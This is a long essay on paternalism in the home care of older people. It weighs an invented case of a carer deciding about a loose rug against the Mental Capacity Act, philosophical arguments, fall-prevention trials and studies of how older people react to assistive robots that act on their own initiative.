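Ruth's memory trouble complicates this, because a right to decide is of little use to someone who can't make the decision. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* begins with five principles:

- People have capacity unless someone establishes that they lack it.
- Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them decide have failed.
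- An unwise decision is not enough to show that a person lacks capacity.
- Anyone who acts or decides for a person without capacity must do so in that person's best interests.
- Before acting, they must consider whether a less restrictive way would achieve the purpose as effectively.

Best interests is the fourth principle, and it applies only if the first three do not leave the decision with the person. A carer who starts by asking whether the rug is in Ruth's best interests has skipped the first three.

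Legal Action Group's *An overview of the Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers the four parts of the test of capacity. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it, and communicate a decision. Someone who can't do one of these lacks capacity for that decision if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, rather than plain stubbornness. The relevant information includes the likely consequences of deciding either way, so Ruth would need to understand that the rug could make her fall and that a fall could put her in hospital.

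Ruth may meet the requirement to retain information even if she can hold it only briefly. If she follows the conversation about the rug, gives her reasons and makes a choice, the choice stands even if she has forgotten the conversation by lunchtime. The carer may need to repeat the conversation, and it would be useful to write down what Ruth said.

Helping Ruth decide can be simple. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* suggest making sure the person is somewhere comfortable, or bringing in an expert to help them express their views. Ruth might find it easier to decide in the morning, with her hearing aid in, standing in the hall while the carer pushes the rug with one foot to show her how it moves.

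If she still can't decide, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires the people deciding her best interests to take into account her past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and the views of those close to her. The safest option is therefore not always the right one. If she has loved a rug for forty years, that should carry some weight in the decision to keep or remove it, even if she can no longer explain why she loves it.

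The law also protects carers who act reasonably. Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* covers acts in connection with someone's care or treatment. The carer must first take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity in the matter, and must reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the act is in their best interests. The protection covers civil claims and criminal charges, including theft, which the Act's official notes give as an example. It could therefore cover a carer who removes a rug from Ruth's hall, but not one who never checked whether she could decide for herself.

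### Soft and hard paternalism

The law's distinction between people who can and can't make a decision closely resembles an argument in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill imagined someone about to cross a bridge that is known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one wants, and he doesn't want to fall into the river.

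Mill then added a less often quoted qualification. If harm is possible but not certain, only the traveller can judge whether his reasons for crossing are good enough. Others should warn him and then let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg developed this into a distinction between soft and hard paternalism. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he defended soft paternalism, which permits stopping people from harming themselves when their choice isn't substantially voluntary, or for just long enough to find out whether it is. A choice may not be voluntary if the person is confused, drunk, under pressure or ignorant of an important fact. Hard paternalism overrides an informed, voluntary choice for the chooser's own good.

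If the rug's rubber backing has worn out and Ruth hasn't noticed, a carer who stops her before she steps on it to tell her is practising soft paternalism. Taking the rug away when she knows about the backing and still wants the rug is hard paternalism. The justification for soft paternalism ends once Ruth knows about the backing, because it depends on her not knowing.

Sarah Conly defends hard paternalism in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people are so prone to errors of reasoning that laws may sometimes stop them from acting on their choices, if this serves their own long-term goals and does more good than harm. That argument is easy to apply to the rug, since Ruth wants above all to stay in her own home, a broken hip could well end that, and people are bad at taking small daily risks seriously. But Conly also requires that the intervention work and that no less burdensome one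 would work as well. A carer who can tape the rug down with Ruth's agreement will struggle to show that removing it without her agreement meets that standard.

Soft paternalism is easy to apply too broadly. A carer who finds Ruth's decision baffling can tell themselves that she hasn't really understood it. The more strongly they disagree with her, the less competent she will seem. The rule about unwise decisions stops the carer from treating their disagreement as evidence that she is incompetent.

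### The disability critique of helpful robots

Stereotypes about older people lead others to treat more of their ordinary habits as hazards. *Paternalistic AI*, a short post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre about technology in aged care, describes a hypothetical thirty-year-old whose long bath after work sets off alarms because sensors have told the family how long they have been in the bathroom. A smartwatch then warns them about a glass of wine. Many people accept this kind of monitoring as sensible care for an eighty-year-old, though most would find it intolerable at thirty. The post attributes this to a stereotype of older people as likable but forgetful and fragile, which makes others want to help and then to take over.

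Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) make a similar criticism on behalf of disabled people in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*. They define ableist paternalism as well-meaning interference based on the mistaken assumption that people need help or supervision just because they are disabled. Examples include giving unwanted help, treating adults like children, and dismissing people's decisions on the grounds that they don't know what they need.

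One example is María, an older woman who has had a stroke and now has trouble with her memory, vision and balance. She lives alone and refuses a nurse. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts, but she doesn't want it. If Matthew imposes it anyway, its mere presence is paternalistic, and so is every alert it sends without her consent.

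Ghosh and colleagues call this "robot-mediated paternalism," which happens when a robot takes part in an action intended to benefit a user who is unaware of the aim or doesn't want it. Under this definition, secretly rolling up Ruth's rug counts even if she would have been delighted. They avoid the term "robot paternalism" because robots lack the intentions behind human paternalism, and because people designed the behaviour and should answer for it.

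Their analysis has three levels. The first is structural, where people have unequal power. Ruth's daughter may pay for the robot, and a company may write its rules, before Ruth has any say. The second is design, where somebody decides what counts as a benefit. If the engineers' list of hazards includes loose rugs but omits the distress of losing one, the robot will favour removing them in every home. The third is the encounter, where the robot blocks someone, persuades them, or moves things.

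This is a useful way to trace responsibility, but it doesn't settle the hard cases, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. They accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, for example when the person has dementia. They leave open what Matthew should do if he and his mother can't agree. Their short workshop paper sets out a plan for a checklist, but doesn't test whether designers who used one would build less intrusive robots.

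A more practical objection is that Ruth's poor balance makes a slippery rug a real concern, even if ableism may also explain why a helper is too quick to remove it. How much weight that concern deserves depends on how many falls such changes prevent.

### How many falls do safer homes prevent?

The best summary is a Cochrane review, *Environmental interventions for preventing falls in older people living in the community* (2023), by Lindy Clemson and colleagues. It pools the results of trials and reports them as rate ratios, which divide the rate of falls among people whose homes were made safer by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.74 means 26 percent fewer falls.

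Across 12 trials with 5,293 people, reducing hazards in the home lowered the rate of falls by 26 percent (rate ratio 0.74, 95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 0.91). The rate was 38 percent lower (0.62, 0.56 to 0.70) among people whom the researchers had selected for a higher risk of falling, for example because they had fallen in the past year or needed help with daily activities. There was no reduction among people not selected for risk (1.05, 0.96 to 1.16).

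The effect is large for the higher-risk group. Clemson and colleagues estimated that 1,000 such people would have about 1,850 falls a year without the changes and about 700 fewer with them. Evidence about the worst consequences is much weaker. Two trials found little or no difference in fractures, but Clemson and colleagues had low confidence in that result.

A helper who clears hazards from the home of every person over 65 is probably wasting a lot of effort and goodwill. Ruth is 82 and already has a carer, which puts her closer to the higher-risk group, so somebody should look at her hall.

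The trials give little support to rearranging a person's home without asking, because they tested changes that the person could refuse. Typically, an occupational therapist or another trained person visited somebody who had agreed to take part, looked for hazards, and recommended changes. Many people refused them. In a trial of 530 older people in Sydney, which Robert Cumming and colleagues published in 1999, only about half of the recommended changes were in place a year later. A second paper from the same project, published in 2001, found that people had at least partly followed 216 of 419 recommendations. They were more likely to do so if they believed that changes to the home could prevent falls.

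An assistant should still discuss changes with the person first, even if half of all good advice is ignored. Making the changes without asking might prevent more falls, but the trials showed benefits despite the refusals, and people may well have rejected the changes that suited them least. Someone who doesn't see the point of a change can also reverse it as soon as the carer leaves. For the rug to stay taped down, the assistant has to persuade Ruth that taping it is worth the trouble.

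In the Sydney trial, the visits reduced falls outside the home as well as inside it among people who had fallen in the previous year. Moving a rug can't stop anyone from tripping on a kerb, and Cumming and colleagues suspected that the changes to the home were not the whole explanation. The therapist's advice may also have made people more careful generally. If so, a robot that silently removed every hazard might give Ruth only part of the benefit, because she would learn nothing from it.

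Some of the most effective changes remove nothing from the home. In New Zealand, Michael Keall and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 842 households to have builders fit handrails, grab rails, outdoor lighting and slip-resistant surfaces either immediately or after a three-year wait. Injuries from falls at home dropped by 26 percent. The households included people of all ages, so the result is a useful contrast to the Cochrane finding for unselected older people, although the study measured injuries rather than falls. People may agree to a grab rail more readily because it doesn't require them to give up a rug.

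### What people gain from arranging their own rooms

The case for leaving decisions with Ruth rests on health as well as morality. Some psychologists have argued that having control over their surroundings is good for people's health, and the most famous experiment on the subject dealt partly with furniture.

In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published a study of 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The home's administrator gave a talk on each floor. He told residents on one floor that they should decide how to arrange their rooms and could ask staff to help move the furniture. He let them choose a plant to look after and which evening to see a film. He told residents on the other floor that the staff had tried to make their rooms nice for them. These residents also received a plant, but the nurses watered it, and the staff told them which evening they would see the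 film.

Three weeks later, residents on the first floor reported feeling happier and more active. Langer and Rodin combined several ratings and judged that 93 percent of these residents had improved overall, compared with 21 percent on the other floor. The two groups had received much the same things, and the main difference was whether residents or staff took charge of those things.

The follow-up became even better known. Rodin and Langer returned after 18 months and reported in 1977 that 7 of the 47 people in the first group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the second. This difference, which seemed to show that a talk and a houseplant had halved the death rate, could quite plausibly have been chance. The journal printed a correction in 1978 because they had made an error in the statistical test, and the corrected result fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

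A more basic problem with the design was that each treatment went to one whole floor, so any other difference between the floors, such as a particularly good nurse, could have contributed to the result. We also can't separate the effect of arranging the room from the effects of the plant, the film or the encouraging talk.

In another experiment from 1976, by Richard Schulz, students visited residents of a retirement home over two months. Some residents decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, some couldn't choose but knew in advance, some received visits at random, and some had no visitors. The residents who chose and those who only knew in advance both did better than those who had random visits or none, and there was no clear difference between the first two groups. Perhaps much of the benefit of control comes from not being surprised. If so, it is worth telling Ruth on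 Monday that somebody needs to move the sofa on Thursday, even when she has no choice about it.

Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed up the same residents and reported in 1978 that the benefits hadn't lasted. After the students stopped visiting, the residents who had gained the most declined sharply in health and enthusiasm for life, while the others stayed roughly stable. The original experiment had only 40 residents, but the result is a warning to anyone who offers choice temporarily. If one carer asks Ruth about everything and the replacement asks about nothing, she may feel worse than if nobody had ever asked.

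These studies make it plausible that control matters to older people's wellbeing, but not that taking away one rug would damage anyone's health. They also measure different outcomes from the fall trials, so the two sets of results can't be weighed on a common scale. None of them compares removing a hazard without asking to removing it by agreement, which is the comparison that would be most useful to an assistant.

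### How home-care workers judge risk

Home-care workers have to decide without that evidence, and usually alone. *Caring for people with dementia in their own homes* (Ruston and Backhouse, 2022) draws on interviews with 17 of them, from seven agencies in the East of England. What the workers did depended on how serious the risk seemed, how well they thought they could control it, and how much risk they were willing to tolerate.

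Ruston and Backhouse sorted the situations into three levels of risk. Workers handled low risks, such as verbal aggression, on the spot, with little effect on the client. They tried to manage medium risks, such as falls, smoking and wandering, by controlling what the client could do. High risks, such as serious violence or a kitchen fire, often led the agency to stop providing care.

One client smoked 40 to 60 cigarettes a day. A worker followed him into his bedroom and found him about to throw a lit cigarette into the wardrobe. After that, the workers kept his cigarettes and let him smoke only while they sat with him. This took away a good deal of his freedom, though he could still smoke. It is hard to say that the workers overreacted, because he was risking a fire that could also have killed a neighbour.

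Some workers locked clients in so that they wouldn't get lost, knowing that a locked door could trap them in a fire. One called it a "catch 22." For medium risks, workers tended to put clients' physical safety ahead of the distress that losing control might cause them. Ruston and Backhouse concluded that the point at which workers stepped in might be incompatible with policies that encourage people with dementia to take worthwhile risks.

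Ruth's rug would fall into the middle group, where clients typically lose some autonomy. But because perceived control is important, there may be a way to avoid this. A worker who has a roll of carpet tape, a supervisor who answers the telephone and a written note of Ruth's decision can tolerate the rug more easily than one who has none of these. Many of the workers had trouble getting such support, and described limited training and unreturned calls to health and social services.

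Workers also have a selfish reason to leave things where they are. One described a client who forgot where she had put her belongings and phoned to say that the carers had taken them. A carer who moves such a client's things without telling her risks the same accusation, and it would be partly true because the carer did move them.

The study relied on what workers in one part of England chose to say in interviews, and it concentrated on clients with moderate or advanced dementia. Ruth's trouble is mild, so her carer should have less reason to take control.

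### Ruth's rug

As an invented example, suppose that while the rug is loose, Ruth has a 6 in 100 chance each year of falling at that spot in the hall, and that one fall in ten causes a serious injury. Taping the rug down cuts the chance of a fall to 2 in 100. Removing it cuts the chance to 1 in 100 rather than zero, because people also fall on bare floors.

| The rug | Falls at that spot, per year | Serious injuries, per year |
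|---|---|---|
| Loose | 6 in 100 | 6 in 1,000 |
| Taped down | 2 in 100 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Taken away | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

These figures don't come from the Cochrane review, whose ratios describe programmes for a whole home and can't be applied to one rug.

Compared with doing nothing, taking the rug away prevents five serious injuries a year for every thousand people like Ruth, and taping it down prevents four. If the carer can tape the rug, removing it instead prevents only one more injury per thousand people each year, and all thousand lose their rugs. Taping leaves Ruth with nearly everything she values about the rug.

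The risk from waiting a day is smaller still. A 6 in 100 chance over a year is roughly 1 in 6,000 for a single day, and the daily chance of a serious injury is about 1 in 60,000. If Ruth is out until tomorrow, waiting to ask her adds almost no risk.

If Ruth has capacity, the carer should show her that the rug slides, say plainly what a fall could do to her, and offer to tape the rug down. She may accept, or she may say that tape would ruin the floorboards and that she has walked over that rug for forty years. If she refuses, the rug stays loose. The carer records the conversation and raises the rug again if something changes, such as a new medicine that makes her dizzy, but doesn't bring it up at every visit until she gives in. If the carer's own safety is at risk, Ruth could agree to roll the rug up during visits.

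Ruth's right to take risks with her own safety doesn't extend to her visitors' safety. If her two-year-old great-grandson is coming for tea, the medicine bottles beside the kettle are a danger to him. She would surely want to know this, and she and the carer could put the bottles out of reach for the afternoon, note which side of the kettle each one came from, and put them back when he leaves.

Doubt about Ruth's capacity to decide doesn't by itself transfer the decision to her carer. Suppose she has tripped on the rug twice this month, and her yearly risk of falling there is now 30 in 100. The carer shows her the rug sliding. She agrees that it slides, but a minute later insists that it is nailed to the floor. She may be tired, or she may be unable to use the information. The carer should try again at a better time of day, perhaps with Ruth's daughter there, and tell a supervisor.

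At the higher risk, a week's delay carries about a 1 in 170 chance of a fall and a 1 in 1,700 chance of a serious injury. That justifies hurrying but leaves time for a proper assessment. If Ruth will accept tape in the meantime, the delay becomes safer. If she turns out to be unable to make this decision, those acting for her should still begin with the tape, because it is less restrictive than removal and respects what she has always wanted. If she kept pulling the tape up and tripping, they might take the rug away, and it would be better to hang it on the wall where she can see it than to put it in the spare room.

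A robot is badly placed to make this judgment. It could usefully record that Ruth has tripped twice, but tripping doesn't show whether she understands the danger. The robot should pass the information to someone who can talk to her about it, provided she has agreed to such reports. Otherwise it would be treating her as Matthew's robot would treat María.

In an immediate emergency, the risk is much higher. Ruth is coming down the hall with a pan of hot soup and can't see over it that the rug has bunched up in front of her. Her chance of tripping in the next few seconds might be 1 in 4, about 1,500 times the ordinary risk for a whole day. As in Mill's bridge example, the carer should shout "Stop!" if there is time, and otherwise kick the rug flat or steady her. A robot should probably only give the warning, unless its makers have shown that it can touch a moving 82-year-old without knocking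 her over.

Once Ruth has put the pan down, the emergency is over, and the carer no longer has permission to act without asking. The carer can tell her what happened and ask again about the tape. She may give a different answer now that she has nearly fallen. If she doesn't, the carer should straighten the rug and leave it in the hall.

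## How older people respond to robots that act on their own initiative

Researchers have often asked older people how much initiative a household robot should take, but they have rarely studied how people react after a robot rearranges their home. Most participants watched films of robots or discussed imaginary ones, and taking the initiative usually meant that the robot spoke first. To guess how Ruth would react if a robot put her medicine bottles in a cupboard, we have to start from how people react to reminders, warnings and drawers that close by themselves.

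### More useful and more intrusive

Villa, Hervás and Cabañero (2025) studied reactions to SHARA, a socially assistive robot, meaning one that helps mainly by interacting with people rather than by doing physical work. They made a series of videos in which the robot's level of initiative ranged from simply being present to acting with full autonomy. Participants rated its behaviour for usefulness, appropriateness, intrusiveness and naturalness.

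The older participants found the robot more useful, but also more intrusive, when it took more initiative. They found intermediate levels of initiative the most acceptable, particularly those in which the robot used dialogue.

A designer who asked older people only whether a robot would be useful would therefore build the one that acts most on its own initiative. Ruth could agree that a robot that put everything away would be useful and still not want it in her kitchen.

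Dialogue may do well because the robot notices the problem and the person decides what to do about it. For example, a robot might tell Ruth that a bottle is close to the edge of the counter and let her decide where to put it. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the earlier advice that a carer should do the noticing and leave Ruth an easy choice.

Watching a video of an intrusive robot is milder than living with one. The robot doesn't interrupt the viewer's own telephone call, the viewer sees one intervention rather than repeated ones, and the objects on the screen belong to someone else. We can't determine from the ratings whether real life would make people less tolerant for these reasons, or more tolerant because they got used to the robot.

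### Danger makes initiative more welcome

Earlier research shows that people don't have a single attitude to robots acting on their own initiative. RoboCare, an Italian project, built a model home with cameras, software that tracked whether the resident was keeping to a daily schedule, and a mobile robot that talked to the resident. *Proactive Assistive Technology* (Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues, 2007) describes a study in which 40 people aged 56 to 88 were shown eight short films of an actor at home with the robot.

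In three films, the actor asked the robot for something, such as the location of their glasses. In three others, the robot spoke up about safety or health because a pot was burning, the actor had fainted, or breakfast would have spoiled a medical test. In the last two, it suggested going for a walk or ringing a friend on his birthday. Participants scored each situation from 0 to 4.

| Situation | Usefulness of the robot | Preference for its help |
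|---|---|---|
| Robot speaks first about safety or health | 2.74 | 2.48 |
| Person asks the robot | 2.44 | 2.13 |
| Robot speaks first with a suggestion | 1.94 | 1.76 |

The films in which the robot acted on its own initiative ranked both first and last. Cesta and colleagues concluded that people found suggestions about unimportant things a bit irritating. In one film, the robot told the actor that they had been at home all day and should go out for a walk. The actor didn't feel like it and decided to water the plants instead.

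The films differed in how serious the situation was as well as in who spoke first, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of initiative. That would take two films about the same problem, one in which the actor asks for the glasses and one in which the robot mentions unprompted that they are in the kitchen. In an emergency, a robot usually has to act first, since somebody who has fainted, for example, can't ask for help. The scores show that people want help in an emergency, but not that they like initiative for its own sake.

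The robot in the films also did very little. When the pot burned, it went to the living room and told the actor, who walked to the kitchen and turned off the stove. When the actor fainted, it asked whether they were all right and, when they didn't answer, called their son. The study therefore supports a robot that warns Ruth that her rug has bunched up, but provides no evidence about one that rolls the rug up and puts it away.

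An earlier study by some of the same researchers had asked people to imagine a domestic robot. The older participants wanted a small one that intruded as little as possible, couldn't roam the house and simply did the tasks it was given. The people who watched the films seemed more relaxed and expressed little apprehension about the robot making decisions, with an average score of 1.38 out of 4. Cesta and colleagues thought that seeing what a real robot could do had replaced ideas from science fiction.

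That is plausible, but the researchers also contrasted imagined robots with "actual interactions," when their participants had only watched an actor interact with the robot. Participants rated complete freedom of movement for the robot at just 1.52, and preferred it to move around only when it had a specific job to do. The researchers described them as fairly healthy and well educated, so they may not have been thinking about a robot they would need soon.

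Draper and Sorell (2016) examined this question through conflicts in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people*. They held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK, with a total of 123 older people, family carers and paid carers. The participants discussed four written stories about a Care-O-bot, a mobile robot with an arm, but did not have to live with the robot's decisions.

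In one story, Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers. Her robot suggests several times a day that she walk to the window, and reminds her to take her antibiotics and to rest her leg on a stool when she sits down. She is grateful for the antibiotic reminders, but the ones about the stool annoy her because she hardly ever forgets and likes to get comfortable first. Sometimes she puts her leg down so that the cat can sit on her lap. When the nurse asks whether she is moving around more, she always says yes, although she ignores the robot's suggestions to walk.

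The groups tended to agree that autonomy often comes before other values, such as privacy and social contact, except safety in certain cases. They preferred compromise, persuasion and negotiation to overruling someone. They also thought that any agreement between the user and the robot's provider before the robot arrived was relevant.

Draper and Sorell had already argued in 2014 that autonomy should take priority, and they coded the English transcripts themselves, looking for the six values they had proposed. This could have biased the result. But they didn't tell the participants about their framework, and colleagues at the other sites looked for evidence that didn't fit it, so their finding deserves some weight.

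They agree with Cesta and colleagues that safety gives a robot more room to act. But safety covers both a burning pot and Marie's leg, and a helper can describe almost any household habit as a risk. Ruth's rug has been in the hall for years. On most days it is more like the footstool than the fire, so she will probably see daily warnings about it as nagging.

### Doing a job and deciding that it needs doing

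In some experiments, older people preferred the more autonomous robot, which seems to contradict this. For *Evaluating levels of automation with different feedback modes* (2023), 27 older adults tried an assistive robot that cleared a table. The researchers combined three levels of automation with two kinds of feedback. High automation with voice feedback produced the best interaction overall.

In user studies of a table-setting robot, more automation made the interaction more fluent, but requiring people to control some of the robot's actions made it more collaborative. The better level of automation depends on whether the aim is to get the table set or to keep the person active.

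Everyone knew that one robot was there to clear the table and the other to set it, so neither robot had to decide whether the table needed attention. The researchers varied how much of the job the robot did by itself. Once Ruth has asked for her lunch things to be cleared, she probably doesn't want to be asked about each fork, but that doesn't mean she would like a robot to clear the table unasked while her half-finished crossword is on it. The robots worked in experimental setups rather than in people's homes, so the participants' own belongings weren't at risk.

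Some participants in *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023) would let a robot chop vegetables but not choose the ingredients. Two others were open to any task the robot could manage.

Moving Ruth's medicine bottles to a cupboard takes less physical skill than chopping an onion. But it changes how she remembers her tablets, so it is much more like choosing the ingredients than chopping them. A robot's makers could easily miss this if they classified tasks by how difficult or dangerous the movements were.

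Older people can want both obedience and initiative from a robot. Vincze, Bajones and colleagues surveyed 113 older people, with an average age of 76, while developing a home robot called Hobbit (*User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults*, 2016). Of those who answered each question, 72.6 percent agreed that the robot should do only what they told it to, and 77.6 percent wanted it to remind them about their medication. Given the numbers who answered, at least 52 people must have agreed with both.

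They weren't necessarily being inconsistent, because they may have meant that they want to choose what the robot does without having to start it each time. When Ruth sets up a reminder for eight o'clock, she has told the robot to give it, even though the robot speaks first. Almost everybody also wanted the robot to look after its own battery, which affects nothing of theirs.

In *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026) interviewed four people in their 70s and 80s about robotic furniture. This is the smallest of the studies, but the closest to the problem of moving things. The prototype was a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carried things to fixed places in the home.

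In the first interviews, which were about daily difficulties, participants said they forgot what was in their drawers and where they had put things they seldom used. One kept medicine within sight and reach. Another kept empty snack items in view to check whether they had taken their medicine. Almost any tidying robot would treat these items as rubbish, and throwing them away would remove the person's only record of having taken the dose.

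The researchers then showed the same four people videos of the furniture and described situations in which they might use it. Participants often wanted the system to ask before it closed a drawer or moved, and to explain what it was about to do. One wanted to adjust the speed of the drawers to avoid being startled. Another wanted a spoken warning of how the cart would move through the home.

But all four wanted the cart to approach by itself when both their hands were full. Two also liked the idea of the medicine drawer opening, with a spoken reminder, when a dose was due.

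Full hands would make a difference because the cart can detect the need from what the person is carrying, and someone with a bag in each hand can't easily press a button. If the cart misjudges the situation, the person can ignore it, but a drawer that closes at the wrong moment could pinch their fingers or hide what they were looking for. The person who welcomed the cart when their hands were full wanted it to come as a seat only when asked, so whether it needed permission to approach depended on the purpose.

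The wish for advance notice also fits Schulz's finding that predictable visits helped residents about as much as visits they scheduled themselves.

Four interviews are too few to show how common these preferences are. Lee and colleagues' scenarios already included confirmation steps, which may have encouraged participants to ask for them. The furniture also didn't move anything the participants owned. Even in the planned system, the cabinet only recommends a drawer when someone asks where to put an object, and the person puts it there. The researchers didn't ask participants about a cabinet that reorganised itself overnight.

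### When an offer of help feels like an insult

People can object to a robot's help even when it would work perfectly. *Could Robots Help Older People with Age-Related Nutritional Problems?* reports a survey in which older people were less willing than younger ones to have a robot remind them about meals and drinks. The researchers explained this with politeness theory, according to which everyone tries to protect their public self-image, or "face." Offering people help can threaten their face by implying that they need it, and a reminder can sound like an order.

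The survey doesn't establish this explanation, though it is sensible. Advice about diet should threaten a person's self-image too, yet older and younger people didn't differ significantly in how they felt about it. Perhaps people of any age can need advice on what to eat, while being told to eat lunch suggests that you have forgotten something basic.

If a robot silently puts Ruth's bottles away, she could conclude that somebody thinks she can't look after her own counter, even though the robot gave her no order. An apology for the inconvenience wouldn't address this, because the cupboard may be convenient.

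Having a robot at all can be embarrassing. *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots* describes what happened when researchers installed two small robots, Lizz and Misty, in people's homes. Some older participants felt ashamed because the robot might show that they needed care. A caregiver thought Lizz, which was smaller, would be less embarrassing. Some participants preferred Misty because they could knock Lizz over too easily. Others had no such worries and described the robot as a member of the family.

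Ruth's visitors may notice the changes a robot makes to her home as well as the robot itself. If it labelled all her cupboards, she might find the sugar more easily, but her friends would see the labels every time they came for coffee. She may prefer to spend a minute looking for the sugar rather than have the labels.

People also tend to think this sort of help is for somebody else. Participants in the cooking study thought reminders and help with dressing might be useful to people in other circumstances, such as those with dementia. So a survey can find that most older people approve of a feature that few of them want for themselves. It would be safer to ask Ruth whether she wants a robot to move her own bottles than to ask her whether robots should help forgetful people with their medicine.

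Some of the resistance comes from fear rather than pride. In *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025) found that healthy older people worried that accepting an AI agent into their home might increase their chances of developing dementia. People who watched the RoboCare films were also somewhat concerned about becoming dependent on the robot for mental tasks, with an average score of 2.48 out of 4. Neither study tested whether such help weakens anyone's memory. But Ruth is likely to switch off an assistant that dismisses this worry. Offering to help her with her own system would respect the worry better than taking the system over.

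### What people want when their memory gets worse

Chang and colleagues used storyboards (short picture stories) to present possible futures with AI agents. After each one, they asked participants whether the need it showed was real and whether the agent had gone too far. Sixteen participants were healthy older adults. Another nine had memory problems and took part with a family caregiver.

The healthy participants didn't want an agent before the first signs of decline, but if those signs came, they wanted immediate access to one that already knew their preferences and habits. These wishes seem hard to reconcile, since an agent needs time to learn.

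Ruth's care notes could help with this if her carer writes down Ruth's reasons while Ruth can still explain them. Without notes, a robot that arrived three years later would have to infer those reasons from what she did, and by then she might no longer be doing it consistently. Keeping the notes wouldn't require Ruth to accept a robot now.

The participants who already had memory problems were more interested in what an agent could do for other people. They wanted it to ease the burden they felt they were placing on their carers. They also speculated that an agent could speak up for their needs, if it knew them well, when they were less able to.

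In Ruth's house, such an agent might spend more time preventing changes than making them. If a new carer started clearing the counter, it could explain that Ruth uses the bottles to keep track of her tablets. Ruth might welcome that kind of initiative.

People with memory trouble and their carers had concerns about the agent's role and its access to personal information, so it would be a mistake to conclude that people with memory trouble simply want more automation. Their family members were also present at the interviews, and it must be hard to tell a researcher that you don't want more help while the daughter who provides most of it is sitting next to you. Most participants had fairly low incomes, a useful contrast with RoboCare's well-educated group, but nine pairs is a small sample.

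A wider review, *Independent Living for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, found mixed views of robots among people with memory and thinking problems and those around them. Several studies suggested that robots could increase people's autonomy by supporting their memory and helping them manage tasks. Others reported concerns that robots could impose outside control and limit their choices.

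The same reminder could give Ruth more control if she set it up so she could manage her own tablets, or less if her daughter set it up and Ruth can't turn it off.

The storyboards also left out situations that required physical help, so they provide little evidence of how older people would respond to a robot that moves furniture. Ruth might welcome an agent that remembered her appointments but object strongly if it touched her shelves.

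### Living with a robot for a few weeks

Few of these researchers left a working robot in somebody's home, but Vincze and colleagues lent one to 18 people who lived alone, for three weeks each. Seven of them lived in Austria, seven in Sweden and four in Greece. The robot, Hobbit, was 125 centimetres tall and had one arm. The 16 people in the statistical analysis were between 75 and 89 years old. Participants could use whichever functions they liked, whereas earlier home robots had often followed a fixed script.

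Hobbit could pick things up from the floor, which makes the Hobbit study the main one in which a robot physically moved people's own belongings. Participants valued this function most, but it worked without difficulties on only 18 percent of 372 days. They still said they would want it if it worked, and their scepticism tended to disappear when they saw the robot pick something up.

*The Mutual Care Robot*, a page by ICS-FORTH, one of the project's research partners, describes a more ambitious aim of preventing falls by having the robot clear all objects from the floor. If it did this unasked, it would be changing the person's environment every day.

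Participants in the trial could choose which functions to use, so the popularity of the pick-up function is mainly evidence about help they wanted. It doesn't show that people would accept a robot moving their things without asking. A dropped pen is rarely where its owner wants it, and bending down to get it can be difficult or dangerous at 80. But Ruth keeps her slippers beside her bed so she can put her feet into them when she gets up. A robot searching the floor for hazards might treat both as out of place.

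In the trial, Hobbit couldn't cross some of the thresholds between rooms, so the researchers fitted ramps and mats. Vincze and colleagues noted that people don't always welcome additions to their homes, though they didn't count how many objected. A robot that needs a clear floor could easily lead to a series of such requests. Ruth might be asked to accept a ramp, then to move the hall table, until her home suits the robot better than it suits her.

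Participants' overall acceptance of the robot was mixed. Their attitude to it was generally positive, but their emotional attachment weakened over the three weeks, mainly because of technical problems. The robot also did not make them feel safer from falls, as measured by a standard questionnaire. Because it failed so often, it is hard to separate participants' opinions of its behaviour from their annoyance at the failures.

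Some of their complaints would apply to a reliable robot too. They wanted it silent and dark at night, and found even its eyes too bright. After about two hours they got tired and sent it back to its charging station. Vincze and colleagues recommended adding a button that would cancel whatever the robot was doing, even from across the room. This would let Ruth stop a robot that was reaching for her bottles, but only if she was there to see it.

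Household robots have improved a great deal since then, so Hobbit's failure rate is mainly of historical interest. Older users may have changed too. Vincze and colleagues expected future older users to be less afraid of technology but more critical of how it worked. An 80-year-old who has used a smartphone for twenty years may accept a robot more readily but have less patience when it puts things in the wrong place.

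In a longer, more recent home study, *A Social Robot in Home Care*, Zhao, Leung and colleagues placed a social robot with 30 people aged 51 to 88 for six weeks, where it ran day and night. Participants found it acceptable and manageable. That is encouraging for robots as companions, but getting used to a talking robot is different from letting one decide where things go in the kitchen.

### Why a few weeks aren't enough

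The table shows how little of this research involved people's own belongings.

| Study | What participants experienced | Did a robot move their belongings? |
|---|---|---|
| Cesta and colleagues | Films of an actor with a robot | No |
| Draper and Sorell | Discussions of written stories | No |
| Vincze and colleagues, home trials | A working robot at home for three weeks | Yes, it picked things up from the floor |
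| *Evaluating levels of automation with different feedback modes* | A robot in an experimental setup | No, it cleared a table set up for the experiment |
| Villa and colleagues | Videos of a robot | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Picture stories about AI agents | No |
| Lee and colleagues | Videos of robotic furniture | No |

None of these researchers observed a robot rearranging someone's shelves, drawers or furniture over several months. A three-week study could miss later changes in a person's reaction, which could go in either direction. Ruth might be furious when she first found her bottles in the cupboard but prefer them there by spring. Or she might laugh at the first few changes, then gradually stop trusting her memory because things were never where she remembered leaving them.

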